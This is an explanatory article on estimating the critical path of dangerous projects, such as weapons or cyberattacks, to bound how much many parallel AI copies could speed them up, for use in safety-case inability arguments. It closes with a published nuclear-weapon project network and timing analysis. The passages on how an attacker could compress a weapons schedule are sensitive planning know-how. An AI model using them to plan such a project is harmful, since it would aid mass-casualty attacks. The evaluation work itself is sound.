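# Estimating how much of a dangerous project must be done in sequence

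## Why the longest chain of steps limits many AI copies

The critical path of a project is the longest chain of tasks, measured by time, in which each task must wait for the one before. The project cannot finish sooner than that chain allows, however many workers it has. Engineers have scheduled construction and weapons programmes around critical paths since the late 1950s. The idea matters for AI safety because anyone with enough computing power can run many copies of an AI model at once, each counting as one worker, and could use them on a dangerous project such as building a weapon, breaking into a computer network or automating AI research. An estimate of the critical path gives an upper limit on how much faster many copies could finish such a project than one copy working alone.

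### The evaluator's problem

Evaluators in AI companies, government institutes and independent organisations test whether a model can do dangerous work. Their results often feed a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a given setting. The simplest kind is an inability argument, which holds that a model poses no unacceptable risk because it is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one for the systems of that time.

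*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how to argue that a model cannot cause a particular harm. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, lists strategies by which users or the model itself could cause the harm. The team then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the strategies. Developers train the model further on those tasks, for example with human demonstrations. If the model still fails, the evaluators infer that it could not carry out the strategies.

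A test of this kind typically shows what one copy can do, but real deployments are larger. Clymer and colleagues call everything a developer deploys a macrosystem, such as OpenAI's millions of GPT-4 instances together with the staff and software around them. They propose assessing small parts of the macrosystem one at a time, then considering what harm could come from the parts interacting. A limit on what many copies can achieve together belongs in that assessment of interactions, and a proxy task run on one copy does not establish it.

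Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. That figure covers a whole platform, while the evaluator is more concerned with many agents working on one project. Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* cites OpenAI's account that around 10,000 agents working concurrently for 88 hours solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. If every agent worked throughout, the run used 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of one agent's time. The agents were not necessarily 10,000 times faster than a single agent, because many may have duplicated each other's work or followed dead ends that a single agent, learning as it went,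 would have skipped.

Naam argues that extra agents help more with speed than with difficulty. They get through many problems sooner, but on harder problems the gain from each added agent shrinks fast. He concedes that there is less experimental data than he would like. An evaluator can use the critical path to show that the copies would need at least a certain number of weeks, but not that the project is too hard for them.

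A critical path of weeks can still be enough for an inability argument, because such an argument covers a limited period. Clymer and colleagues call this period the deployment window, and their framework requires a new assessment if a developer wants to extend it. If the critical path of a dangerous project is longer than the window, no number of copies can start and finish the project inside it. But work begun in one window can continue in the next, so a reassessment has to account for progress already made. Reassessment also can't take a model out of use once its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public or stolen.

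### Amdahl's law

Computer designers met the same limit in the 1960s, when some proposed building faster machines by joining many processors together. In *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967), Gene Amdahl of IBM argued that the gains would disappoint. For roughly ten years, data management "housekeeping" had made up about 40% of the instructions executed in production runs, and this work appeared to be sequential. Amdahl thought a special-purpose machine might cut this work by half, but was unlikely to cut it to a third. That would leave between 13% and 20% of the original load. Since 1/0.20 is 5 and 1/0.133 is 7.5, he put the maximum speed from parallel processing at five to seven times the sequential rate.

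His paper contains no formula. Later writers turned the argument into what textbooks now call Amdahl's law:

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Let s be the share of the work that is indivisible, and let one worker need one unit of time for the whole project. With N workers, the indivisible share still takes s, while the rest splits evenly and takes (1 − s)/N. The speedup is how many times faster N workers finish than one. As N grows, (1 − s)/N shrinks towards zero, so the total time approaches s and the speedup approaches 1/s, the speedup ceiling.

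If a tenth of the work must be done in sequence (s = 0.1), ten copies finish 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred copies 9.2 times, and 30,000 copies 9.997 times. The maximum speedup is 10 times, so the first ten copies provide more than half of it, and the next 29,990 add less than the first ten.

Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing improves by nearly as much. The same holds for AI models. Adding copies speeds up a project only up to the ceiling, while a model that works twice as fast also shortens the steps that must be done in sequence, at least where those steps consist of reasoning and writing code. A faster model does not shorten a step that waits on a delivery or a physical process.

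The law also assumes a fixed amount of work. Some computer scientists have objected that people who get more processors usually take on bigger problems, in which the serial share is smaller. But a fixed amount of work is the right assumption for an evaluator assessing one defined project.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence that the law describes AI agents. It tested teams of one to five agents, with every agent in a team running the same model, on sets of twenty programming subtasks assigned in advance. In the most parallel version, eighteen subtasks were independent. In a mixed version ten formed a chain, and in the most serial version sixteen depended on one another. Teams gained most on the parallel version, less on the mixed one and almost nothing on the serial one. Even on the parallel version, the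 measured speedups fell significantly short of the formula, which allows about 3.6 for five agents. Two of the three models tested accounted for most of the shortfall, and the third, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did not fall significantly short. The serial shares in the formula match counts of subtasks, which is exact only if every subtask takes equally long. Five agents are also far fewer than 30,000. The trial therefore supports the general shape of the limit, but not any particular value of it for a larger project.

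Part of the shortfall in such systems comes from overhead that Amdahl's formula leaves out. *SquidAgent* (2026) notes that parallel teams of agents often miss the speedup their designers expected and can be slower than a single agent. One cause is that every worker has to rediscover conventions and decisions that a lone agent would work out once and reuse. An evaluator who ignores this overhead will overstate what many copies can do, but that is safer than relying on the overhead to slow them down, since better coordination could reduce it without any change in the project itself.

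### Project networks and slack

Amdahl's formula needs a value for s, which the total amount of work does not provide. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku puzzles. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill many blanks independently. In a hard one, each blank depends on others, so the solver has to reason through a long chain of steps. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the stack.

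For a project made of many different tasks, planners find the longest chain by drawing a project network, which shows the tasks, how long each takes, and which others must finish before it can start. Two groups developed this method at about the same time. The chemical company DuPont and the computer maker Remington Rand developed the critical path method to schedule the building and maintenance of chemical plants. The US Navy developed PERT (Program Evaluation and Review Technique), which uses three durations for each task instead of one, for its Polaris submarine missile. The consulting firm Booz Allen, which worked on Polaris, dates the idea to a dinner in 1957, when one of its analysts sketched the programme's tasks on the tablecloth and saw a critical path through them.

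The planner first works forward from the start of the project, giving each task the earliest start that its predecessors allow. A task where several chains meet can't start until all of them have finished. The project's length is the time from its start until the last task finishes. The planner then works backward from that finish, giving each task the latest start that would not delay the end. The difference between a task's latest and earliest start is its slack. Tasks on the critical path have none, so a week's delay to any of them delays the whole project by a week.

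### An example with seven tasks

Suppose a project has seven tasks, A to G, and one copy can do any of them in the number of weeks given.

| Task | Weeks | Must follow | Earliest start (week) | Earliest finish (week) | Slack (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | none | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 10 | A | 4 | 14 | 0 |
| C | 6 | A | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| D | 8 | A | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| E | 12 | B and C | 14 | 26 | 0 |
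| F | 6 | D | 12 | 18 | 8 |
| G | 4 | E and F | 26 | 30 | 0 |

Three chains lead from start to finish. A-C-E-G takes 26 weeks, A-D-F-G takes 22, and A-B-E-G takes 30. The longest chain, A-B-E-G, is the critical path. The critical-path length, T∞, is the time an unlimited number of workers would need. The total work, T1, is the time one worker would need to do all seven tasks, which is 50 weeks. The serial fraction s is the critical-path length divided by the total work, 30/50 or 0.6, and the speedup ceiling is 50/30, or 1.67.

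Two copies are enough to reach that ceiling. One does A, B, E and G without a break. The other waits for A to be finished, then does C from week 4 to week 10, D until week 18 and F until week 24, two weeks before the first copy needs the result for G. The project ends in week 30. Any number of extra copies would have nothing useful to do unless they could divide the tasks.

For two copies, Amdahl's formula with s = 0.6 gives a speedup of only 1.25, because it assumes that all other work stops while the serial share is being done. In the network, C, D and F proceed alongside the chain. The two calculations give the same maximum speedup but differ below it, which is one reason "serial fraction" has competing meanings.

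Slack shows where faster work would help. D and F share eight weeks of slack, so together they could run eight weeks late without delaying the project, and halving the time for D would not shorten it. Cutting B from 10 weeks to 6 would shorten the project to 26 weeks. The path A-C-E-G would then be just as long, so cutting B further would gain nothing unless C became shorter too.

### What an evaluator has to estimate

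Everything in the example is given. For a real project an evaluator has to estimate the dependencies, the durations and the available routes.

A dependency is hard if the nature of the work imposes the order, and discretionary if planners chose the order and could drop it, with some drawbacks or risk. If only G, and not E, needed the result of B, the longest chain would be A-C-E-G. The project would then take 26 weeks and the ceiling would rise to 1.92, even if no task were done faster.

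The task durations determine which chain is longest and how long it is. The example gives each task one fixed duration for one kind of worker. The time a real task takes varies, and an evaluator may only have records of how long it took people, which may not match how long an AI model would take.

A route is one of several alternative sets of tasks that reach the same goal. The 30-week minimum applies to one route, and it limits the goal only if no other route has a shorter chain. Clymer and colleagues face the same difficulty in their inability argument, which requires a red team about as good as real attackers at finding strategies. They admit that this could be hard to justify, because a red team is unlikely to consider every strategy. Computer science gives another reason for caution. Liu and colleagues point out that people can sometimes solve an inherently serial problem approximately,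 in parallel, and well enough for practical use. Having many copies also changes which routes are worth taking. One copy that could finish the seven tasks in 50 weeks would have no reason to take a route with 200 weeks of total work and a 15-week critical path. Someone with thousands of copies could use that route to reach the goal in 15 weeks instead of 30.

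## What "serial fraction" can mean

Writers on parallel work use "serial fraction" for at least four different ratios. In the seven-task example, these ratios range from 0.16 to 1. Depending on which ratio an evaluator uses, many copies seem to finish the project up to 6.25 times as fast, or no faster.

| Ratio | Question it answers | Value in the seven-task example | Largest speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
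| Work that holds up everything else ÷ total work | How much faster than one worker, if all other work divides evenly? | 8/50 = 0.16 | 6.25 |
| Critical-path length ÷ total work | How much faster than one worker, given the order of the tasks? | 30/50 = 0.6 | 1.67 |
| Critical-path length ÷ time a team took | How much faster than that team? | 30/30 = 1, for a team of two | 1 |
| Work that AI can neither do nor speed up ÷ total work | How much faster than one person, with AI of any speed? | 16/50 = 0.32, if only a person can do B and C | 3.1 |

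### Four ratios under one name

In Amdahl's formula, s is the share of one worker's time that cannot be divided, and the rest is assumed to divide perfectly. In the seven-task example, only A and G cannot overlap with any other task, because every other task waits for A, and G waits for every other task. A and G take 8 of the 50 weeks, which gives a ceiling of 6.25 on the speedup. That ceiling is far too high because the remaining 42 weeks do not divide perfectly, since E has to wait for B and C, and F has to wait for D.

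The ratio s, critical-path length divided by total work, takes that order into account. *Scheduling Theory and Task-Parallel Algorithms I* (Leiserson, 2022) calls the inverse of s, T1/T∞, the "parallelism" of a job, the average amount of work available at each step along the longest chain. In the example, the parallelism is 1.67, so there is enough work to keep an average of 1.67 copies busy over the 30 weeks.

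Records of real projects usually give the time a team took and seldom the time one person would have needed. Dividing the critical-path length by the team's time gives a ratio that looks like s but has a different baseline. Two workers can finish the seven tasks in 30 weeks, which is the critical-path length, so the ratio for that team is 1 and extra copies working at the same speed would not finish sooner. An evaluator who divided the team's 30 weeks by 1.67 would predict a finish in week 18, but no number of such copies could finish that early.

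The opposite mistake is to put the team's ratio into Amdahl's formula. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* (Shi, 1996) works through a case with ten processors. Serial work takes up 60% of the run, say six seconds out of ten, and all ten processors share the parallel work in the other four. With s = 0.6, the formula gives a speedup of only 1.6 over one processor. But one processor would need 46 seconds, 6 for the serial work and 40 for the rest, so the real speedup is 4.6. The serial share of the one-processor run is 6/46, or 0.13, and with that value the formula also gives 4.6. Dividing the team's ratio by the team's speedup over one worker converts it into s. Skipping this step makes many copies look less useful than they are, which is the more dangerous error in a safety case.

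"Serial fraction" can also mean the share of work that AI can neither do nor speed up. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) uses the share of a task's decisions that need human judgement as the serial fraction. If about 10% of scientific labour is insight of this kind and AI handles the other 90%, science could go at most about ten times as fast. Liang describes the model as stylised. It treats a task's decisions as roughly independent, so it has no longest chain of dependent steps.

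People can often divide the work that AI cannot do. Suppose B and C need a person and AI does everything else in no time. One person then finishes in 16 weeks, 3.1 times as fast as the original 50 weeks. Two people can do B and C side by side and finish in 10 weeks, five times as fast. If AI can do every task, the share of work that needs a person is zero, and 1/0 sets no limit on the speedup, but any number of copies working at the original speed still need 30 weeks. This second case may be more relevant to dangerous projects, since Liang argues that exploiting existing knowledge, including known biology and known cyberattacks, needs almost no new human judgement.

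The size of this share also depends on what counts as AI doing the work. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) cites industry evidence that engineers use AI for about 60% of their work but can fully delegate at most 20% of their tasks. If AI did its part in no time, the 60% figure would allow a speedup of 2.5 and the 20% figure only 1.25. Both figures will go out of date as models improve, but any order that the work itself requires will stay the same.

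Shi advises comparing times instead of quoting serial percentages. For an evaluator, that means recording T1 and T∞ in weeks and noting who the workers were.

### Limits from total work and the longest chain

Computer scientists call T1 the work of a job and T∞ its span. N workers do at most N worker-weeks of work in a week, so they need at least T1/N to finish the job. They also need at least T∞, so the job takes at least the larger of T1/N and T∞.

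There is an upper limit as well, if the workers follow one simple rule: nobody stays idle while a task is ready to start. Any schedule that obeys this rule takes at most

T∞ + (T1 − T∞)/N

The reasoning goes back to *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies* (Graham, 1966). It starts from the task that finishes last and the latest moment before that task began when some worker was idle. The task can't have been ready then, or the idle worker would have started it. So it must have been waiting for another task, which someone was working on at that moment. Repeating this step from the earlier task, and so on back to the start, gives a chain of dependent tasks in which, whenever any worker is idle, another is working on the chain.

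Periods when at least one worker is idle therefore total at most T∞. In the worst case they total exactly T∞ and only one worker is busy during them, so T∞ of the total work gets done in that time. All N workers are busy the rest of the time, so they finish the remaining T1 − T∞ of work in (T1 − T∞)/N.

Brent derived the same limit differently in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions* (1974), starting with a schedule for unlimited processors in which every operation takes one unit of time. With only p processors, a step that contained m operations takes m/p units, rounded up, and adding up the steps gives the limit. Graham's argument is closer to a real project because the tasks in it can have different lengths and a worker who starts one has to finish it.

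For two workers in the seven-task example, the lower limits are 25 and 30 weeks and the upper limit is 30 + 20/2, or 40 weeks. The best schedule takes 30 weeks. If the workers start C and D in week 4 and leave B until week 10, B ends in week 20, E in week 32 and G in week 36, even though nobody is ever idle while a task is ready. Textbooks often give a looser upper limit, T1/N + T∞, which appears in lecture slides from MIT (2024). Here it is 55 weeks, longer than one worker would need alone.

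### Amdahl's formula as a minimum

Dividing T1 by the upper limit on time gives a lower limit on speedup:

T1 / (T∞ + (T1 − T∞)/N) = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

This is Amdahl's formula with s = T∞/T1. With this s, the formula gives the minimum speedup that N workers will reach if none of them sits idle while a task is ready. Their speedup can't exceed the smaller of N and 1/s. For two workers on the seven tasks, the guaranteed minimum is 1.25, the poor schedule above reaches 1.39, and the best one reaches 1.67.

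Two projects with the same s can lie at opposite ends of this range. If a project consists of ten independent one-week tasks, its total work is 10 weeks and its longest chain is one week, so s = 0.1, and ten workers finish ten times as fast as one. Another project of the same size might begin with one week of work that only one worker can do, followed by nine weeks of work that can be split perfectly among the workers. It also has s = 0.1, but ten workers need 1.9 weeks, a speedup of 5.3.

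An evaluator who wants to show that copies cannot go faster than some rate should therefore use the smaller of N and 1/s. Amdahl's formula gives a lower figure, by a factor of up to 2 − 1/N, and the gap is widest when N is close to 1/s. At s = 0.1 with a hundred copies, Amdahl's formula gives 9.2 and the bound is 10. With thousands of copies, the two are practically the same.

The guaranteed minimum also depends on conditions that real teams may not meet. Brent explicitly ignores the time that processors spend communicating. *Avalon-M1* (2026) models this time for teams of AI agents and treats Amdahl's formula as the best case. If each line of communication takes 1% of an agent's time and all 51 agents in a team talk to one another, each has half its time left for the task. If they report through a hierarchy instead, they keep 98% of their time on average. In the same model, a team of any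 size is no faster than a single agent once the coordination delay is as large as the share of the work that can be divided.

Better methods can remove much of the time lost to coordination. *MPAC* (2026) presents a protocol for coordinating agents that work for different people. In its developers' own benchmark, the protocol cut that time from 68.65 seconds to 3.02 and made the whole run 4.8 times as fast. The baseline agents coordinated through people, one exchange at a time, so the gain over a well-organised team would be smaller.

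The guarantee can also fail when equipment is scarce. Garey and Graham (1975), in *Bounds for Multiprocessor Scheduling with Resource Constraints*, found that the limits change when tasks compete for shared resources. Suppose B, C and D all need the same machine. The project then takes at least 38 weeks, even with unlimited copies. If the copies use the machine in a bad order, it takes 44 weeks, which exceeds the 40-week maximum guaranteed for two workers. An evaluator can count the extra eight weeks as part of the minimum only if the project could not get a second machine.

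Graham also showed that adding workers can slow a project down if they take tasks from a fixed priority list. In a nine-task example in teaching slides from Harvey Mudd College, three workers finish in 12 units of time. Four workers take 15, because short tasks become ready sooner and occupy the workers when the longest task could have started. Removing some of the dependencies makes three workers take 16. These delays give an evaluator little reassurance, because they come from keeping to a bad list. Graham notes that a suitable new list always lets the larger team finish at least as early as the smaller one.

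Both limits assume that one worker and many workers do the same tasks. Shi gives sorting as a case where they do not. If a simple sorting method's work grows with the square of the list's length, ten workers who each sort a tenth of the list each do a hundredth of the original work, so they finish a hundred times as fast, ignoring the time to merge the parts. That exceeds the limit of N, which is ten here, only because the single worker used a poor method. One worker could also sort the list in ten parts and finish in a tenth of the time. A trial that compares many copies with one badly organised copy will likewise exaggerate the gain from copying.

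### When the thinking gets faster

So far we have assumed that each copy works at the same speed as the people whose times the evaluator used. Liang distinguishes making an AI faster from running more copies of it, and says that an AI that thinks a hundred times as fast as a human researcher could do a year of sequential thinking in a few days, without any parallel work.

A critical path in human weeks usually mixes thinking with waiting that a faster model does not shorten. Let c be the share of the path that consists of thinking, and suppose AI does that part k times as fast. The path then has the length

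T∞(1 − c + c/k)

With c = 0.5 and k = 10, the 30 weeks become 15 weeks of waiting and 1.5 weeks of thinking, or 16.5 in all. Even infinitely fast thinking would leave 15 weeks. Liang's example is a drug that AI designs in seconds but that still needs years of clinical trials. Someone building a weapon would not wait for regulatory approval, though, so an evaluator should count only the waits that the project itself requires.

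*One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) gives a more general form of Amdahl's law, in which each part of a job has its own speedup. It divides each part's share of the original time by its speedup, then adds the results. This matters when AI is much better at some kinds of thinking than at others. Suppose AI does 9 of the 15 weeks of thinking ten times as fast and the other 6 only twice as fast. Those parts shrink to 0.9 and 3 weeks, and the whole path takes 18.9 weeks. Using the average speedup of 6.8, weighted by weeks, would give 17.2 weeks. That is too short because the average gives too little weight to the slow parts, which make up most of the remaining thinking time.

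The value of c has to describe the critical path, not the whole project. *MPAC* shows one way to measure such a share for AI agents. It timed all segments of every run and classed each one as either decision time, when an agent was waiting for the model's response, or coordination overhead. Records of human projects are rarely this detailed, so c will often have to be estimated by judgement.

Faster thinking can also change which chain is longest. In the seven-task example, suppose B is all thinking, E includes 5 weeks of thinking, and everything else is waiting. Half of the 30-week path is then thinking, and with k = 10 the formula gives 16.5 weeks. But A-D-F-G contains no thinking and still takes 22 weeks, so the project takes 22. The formula gives only the new length of the old critical path, which is the minimum time for the project. An evaluator who treats it as the project's length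 will overstate the danger if another chain is now longer. It is more accurate to shorten each task by its own amount and then find the longest chain again.

Waiting also makes the comparison with one worker less useful. T1 adds up the tasks as if one worker did them one after another, but a copy that has ordered a part can do something else until it arrives. In the case just described, one copy could start each wait as soon as possible and do its 1.5 weeks of thinking in the meantime. It would finish in the same 22 weeks as any number of copies, so adding copies would not help, even though the ratio T1/T∞ is 36.5/22, or 1.66. The 22 weeks remain a valid minimum, whoever does the work.

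### Gustafson's objection

The objection that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems comes from Gustafson's *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988). His group at Sandia National Laboratories ran three scientific simulations on 1,024 processors and reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021. He gave the serial share of these programs as 0.4 to 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula seems to allow speedups of only about 110 to 200.

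Gustafson's explanation was that the parallel part of the work grows with the problem, for example when users choose a finer grid, while the time for loading the program and other serial steps stays roughly constant. If s′ is the serial share of the time on a parallel machine with N processors, one processor would need s′ + (1 − s′)N times as long for the larger problem. He called this ratio the scaled speedup, which equals N + (1 − N)s′. With N = 1,024 and s′ = 0.004, it is about 1,020.

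Shi showed that this does not contradict Amdahl's law. Gustafson had measured his percentages on the parallel run. As shares of the time one processor would take, they are about a thousand times smaller, and with those values Amdahl's formula also gives speedups of 1,016 to 1,020. Gustafson's objection holds only as a point about goals, since someone with more workers may choose to do more.

*Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988) points out that in many scientific problems the work grows faster than the size of the problem. If the work grows with the cube of the size, a thousand times the work handles a problem only ten times as large.

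For a fixed dangerous goal, adding work does not bring the finish closer. Suppose an attacker carries out the seven-task project against ten separate targets at once, using twenty copies. The total work is 500 weeks, the longest chain is still 30 weeks, and s falls from 0.6 to 0.06. The speedup over one copy is 16.7, but the attack on the first target still finishes in week 30. If the evaluator wants to know whether anyone can finish within 26 weeks, the answer has not changed. If the evaluator wants to know how much harm an attacker could do in a year, the answer is ten times larger, and Gustafson's objection applies in full.

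It also applies to a single fixed goal when extra work can replace waiting for earlier results. Suppose one step of a project is to try up to five approaches, each taking three weeks, until one works. A single copy would try them in turn and need up to 15 weeks. Five copies could try them all at once and finish in three weeks, though some of their work would turn out to be unnecessary. This helps only if no attempt depends on what was learned from an earlier failure. When the attempts are independent, an evaluator who takes the chain from a lone worker's plan will overestimate the minimum time.

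## Which steps really have to wait: a published weapons-project network

To draw a project network, a planner must list the tasks, decide which must wait for which, and pick a method wherever several would work. Each decision can change the critical path. Most advice about these decisions is for managers who fear finishing late, so it warns mainly about leaving things out. *Ten Best Practices*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), begins with capturing every activity. GAO's *Best Practice 2* warns that a schedule's critical path may be invalid if dependencies are missing or tasks are linked incorrectly.

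Including a link that the work does not require is a more serious mistake for an evaluator than leaving out a task or a link. An omission makes the project look shorter than it is, so the evaluator overestimates the danger. An unnecessary link may lead the evaluator to conclude that no number of copies could finish in time when enough copies could.

The speedup ceiling is an exception because it also depends on total work. Leaving D and F out of the seven-task example cuts the total work from 50 weeks to 36 but leaves the critical path at 30. The ceiling then falls from 1.67 to 1.2, which makes many copies look less useful than they are. An evaluator therefore needs a complete task list to report the ratio, but a minimum time in weeks can still be correct if some tasks are missing.

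The table shows how several changes would affect the example. B, C and D wait for A, E waits for B and C, F waits for D, and G waits for E and F. The total work is 50 weeks in every row.

| Change to the network | Longest chain | Weeks | Speedup ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A-B-E-G | 30 | 1.67 |
| E can start seven weeks after B starts | A-B-E-G | 27 | 1.85 |
| B does not wait for A | B-E-G and A-C-E-G | 26 | 1.92 |
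| The first eight weeks of E need only C | A-C-E-G | 26 | 1.92 |
| E splits into three independent parts | A-B-E-G and A-D-F-G | 22 | 2.27 |
| E splits, and B does not wait for A | A-D-F-G | 22 | 2.27 |

### Hard and discretionary dependencies

*Mandatory vs. Discretionary Dependencies in Project Management*, a page from the training company PMTI, illustrates a hard dependency with a building, which can't go up until its foundation is in place. An evaluator can tell hard dependencies from discretionary ones, which planners chose and could drop, by asking what would happen if the later task started without waiting. The dependency is hard if nobody could do the task at all, and discretionary if starting early would only cost more, carry more risk or break a rule.

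Suppose A is a general plan and B is a software tool that E needs. The team finishes the plan first because changing it could force them to rewrite the tool, but that order is discretionary. If B starts at once, it ends in week 10, the same week as C. E can then start four weeks earlier, and the project takes 26 weeks.

Schedules often do not record which links are discretionary. MPUG, a user group for project-planning software, describes a customer who wanted to mark these links so that he could remove them when the schedule got tight, but the software had no way to do this. An evaluator who starts from an existing schedule will usually have to ask people who know the work which links are discretionary, and they may have followed one order for so long that it seems necessary.

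An attacker can skip regulatory approval and many of the safety reviews, quality checks and budget approvals in a lawful project's schedule, so an evaluator who copies that schedule gets a chain of sequential steps that is too long.

Even when a step seems to have to wait for another step's result, many copies can sometimes start it early. Suppose E needs the result of B, and B has only three possible results. Copies could start three versions of E in week 10, when C is finished, and in week 14 keep the version that matches B's result. The project would end in week 26 instead of week 30, but would take eight extra weeks of work, four on each of the two dropped versions. One copy working alone would gain nothing from this. A large number of copies would have to wait for B only if it had too many possible results to prepare for.

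### Overlaps and lags

Some tasks can partly overlap. For example, E might need only what B produces in its first seven weeks. Planners can express this with a start-to-start link and a lag, which is a fixed wait between two tasks. E can then start in week 11, seven weeks after B starts, and the project ends in week 27. The other types of link are finish-to-start, which is the ordinary one, finish-to-finish, and start-to-finish. A negative lag, called a lead, lets one task start before another has finished.

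GAO advises against most lags because a lag is fixed but may stand for work or delay that varies. This becomes a problem when an evaluator shortens tasks to allow for faster workers. Suppose an AI model does B in two weeks instead of ten. B then ends in week 6, but the seven-week lag still delays E until week 11. Without the lag, E could start in week 10, when C ends, and the project would take 26 weeks instead of 27.

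A lead can fail in the other direction. With B at ten weeks, a lead of three weeks also allows E to start in week 11. But if B takes two weeks, the same lead would allow E to start in week 3, before B has begun. GAO considers leads generally invalid because they imply exact foresight about how long tasks will take.

GAO's remedy is to break tasks into smaller ones with clear handover points. Here B would become a seven-week task that E depends on, followed by a three-week task that only G depends on. The project still takes 27 weeks, but the evaluator can now shorten either part of B and get a sensible answer.

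Some lags are real waits, such as for a delivery, and these lengthen the chain without adding work. If G can't start until three weeks after E finishes, the project takes 33 weeks. One worker could do F during that wait and would still need 50 weeks in all, so the speedup ceiling falls to 50/33, or about 1.52.

### How finely to divide the tasks

If a planner enters E as one task, its 12 weeks are indivisible in the network. But E might consist of three independent four-week parts, which three copies could do at the same time. A-B-E-G would then take 22 weeks, the same as A-D-F-G.

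If B also stopped waiting for A, the longest chain through E would fall to 18 weeks, but D and F would still keep the project going until week 22. Splitting E alone saves eight weeks and freeing B alone saves four, but doing both saves only eight. An evaluator who doubts several entries in a network can't add up the separate savings and has to recalculate the whole network with all the changes made.

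Dividing a task can shorten a project even if the parts must be done in sequence. Suppose the first eight weeks of E need only the result of C, and B matters only for the last four. E can then start in week 10, and its last part starts in week 18, well after B is finished. The project takes 26 weeks. When E was a single task, all of it had to wait for both B and C.

If the parts add up to the original time and the planner discovers no new dependencies, a finer task list can only shorten the calculated chain or leave it unchanged. A coarse list can therefore overestimate the minimum time, which is the unsafe direction. More parts mean more handovers, but an evaluator who leaves out the time for these errs on the safe side.

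An evaluator can start by dividing the tasks on the critical path, and stop when each remaining piece is either work that one worker must do step by step or a wait that nobody can shorten. Other tasks matter only once the critical path is down to the length of the chain they are on. In the example, the evaluator doesn't need to divide D and F until the chain through E is down to 22 weeks.

### Routes and crashing

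An ordinary project network describes one way of reaching the goal. In *Decision CPM* (1967), Crowston and Thompson put competing methods for the same job into one network, each with its own cost, duration and dependencies. At a decision node the planner picks one method, and the tasks that belong only to the others drop out. With unlimited workers, the time to reach the goal is then

T∞ = the minimum, over all routes, of the longest chain in each route

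Each route takes at least as long as its longest chain. The team can choose any route, so the minimum time for the goal is that of the fastest one. Adding a task to a route never shortens this minimum. Adding a route never lengthens it, so an evaluator who overlooks a route can overestimate the minimum time as a result, but cannot underestimate it.

Suppose the team can replace E with eight independent tasks of five weeks each. This new route has 78 weeks of total work instead of 50, but its longest chain takes only 23 weeks. A single copy would keep E and finish in 50 weeks, while many copies would take the new route, so the speedup ceiling is 50/23, or 2.17. When there are several routes, an evaluator has to divide the smallest total work on any route by the shortest critical path on any route. Taking both numbers from the new route would give 78/23, or 3.39, which is too high because it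 compares many copies with a single copy that took the new route when keeping E would have been faster.

Planners can also shorten tasks by spending more on them, which they call crashing. Suppose each week cut from E costs one unit of money and each week cut from B costs two, and that E can't take less than nine weeks or B less than seven. With three units, the best plan cuts E to nine weeks, and the project takes 27 weeks. With nine units, the team can also cut B to seven weeks, and the project takes 24. Spending more has no effect, because both tasks have reached their minimum.

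With unlimited workers, the project's length depends on each task's minimum duration. A task that a team can shorten from 12 weeks to four by adding workers is much like a task that splits into three independent parts. An evaluator who sets a minimum too high may overestimate how long the project must take, which is an error on the unsafe side. For example, if the true minimum for E were six weeks instead of nine, the project could finish in 22 weeks, two weeks sooner than the evaluator thought.

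### A network for a first nuclear weapon

The fullest public network for a dangerous project probably comes from a group at the US Naval Postgraduate School. Skroch's thesis there (2004), *How to optimally interdict a belligerent project to develop a nuclear weapon*, introduced a large project model with alternative routes and crashing (speeding up tasks by adding resources). Harney, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon*, estimated the time, labour, energy and money each task needs at normal and expedited pace. They used these estimates to calculate the earliest completion time for two levels of resources. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2009), in *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project*, used the network to study how outside governments could delay such a project.

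The network has 196 tasks and about 600 dependencies. These include all four kinds of link, with lags. At one decision node, the managers choose among three routes to the input that takes longest to produce. Five limited resources (energy, materials and three grades of labour) and an overall budget constrain the project. Spending more on a task shortens it in proportion, down to its minimum duration. The calculation finds the route and spending that finish the project soonest.

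Planners can easily miss some of these options. Brown and colleagues credit Reed with the first model of this kind, in 1994, and note that it left out alternative routes and crashing. Harney's 2007 talk, *Anatomy of a Project to Produce Nuclear Weapons*, analyzed a single selected route.

The project takes 260 weeks, or five years, with a budget of $380 million, a budget of $480 million, or unlimited resources. Since more money does not shorten it, 260 weeks appears to be the length of the critical path at minimum durations, which is the figure an evaluator needs.

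Brown and colleagues give enough intermediate times to show roughly how this total arises. With full crashing, two of the routes produce the difficult input in about 192 weeks and the third in about 196. About 68 weeks of work follow once the input is in hand. Other preparations for that final stage take about 140 weeks and go on in parallel. The minimum time is therefore

68 + max(140, min(192, 192, 196)) = 260 weeks

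The choice of route makes little difference here, since an analysis limited to any one of the three would have given a total of at most 264 weeks. Supplying the input from outside changes more, because the 192 weeks disappear, the 140 weeks of preparation become critical, and the project takes 208 weeks. Brown and colleagues contrast this result with the belief that having the input is practically the same as having a weapon.

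The 208-week minimum also limits the error from overlooking a route at this decision node. A fourth route that produced the input in 160 weeks would cut the project to 228 weeks. But a route faster than 140 weeks, or even receiving the input from outside with no wait, could not bring the project below 208, because the preparations would still take 140 weeks. This reasoning covers only the decision node in the network. Faster ways to do the preparations or the final stage would lower the minimum itself.

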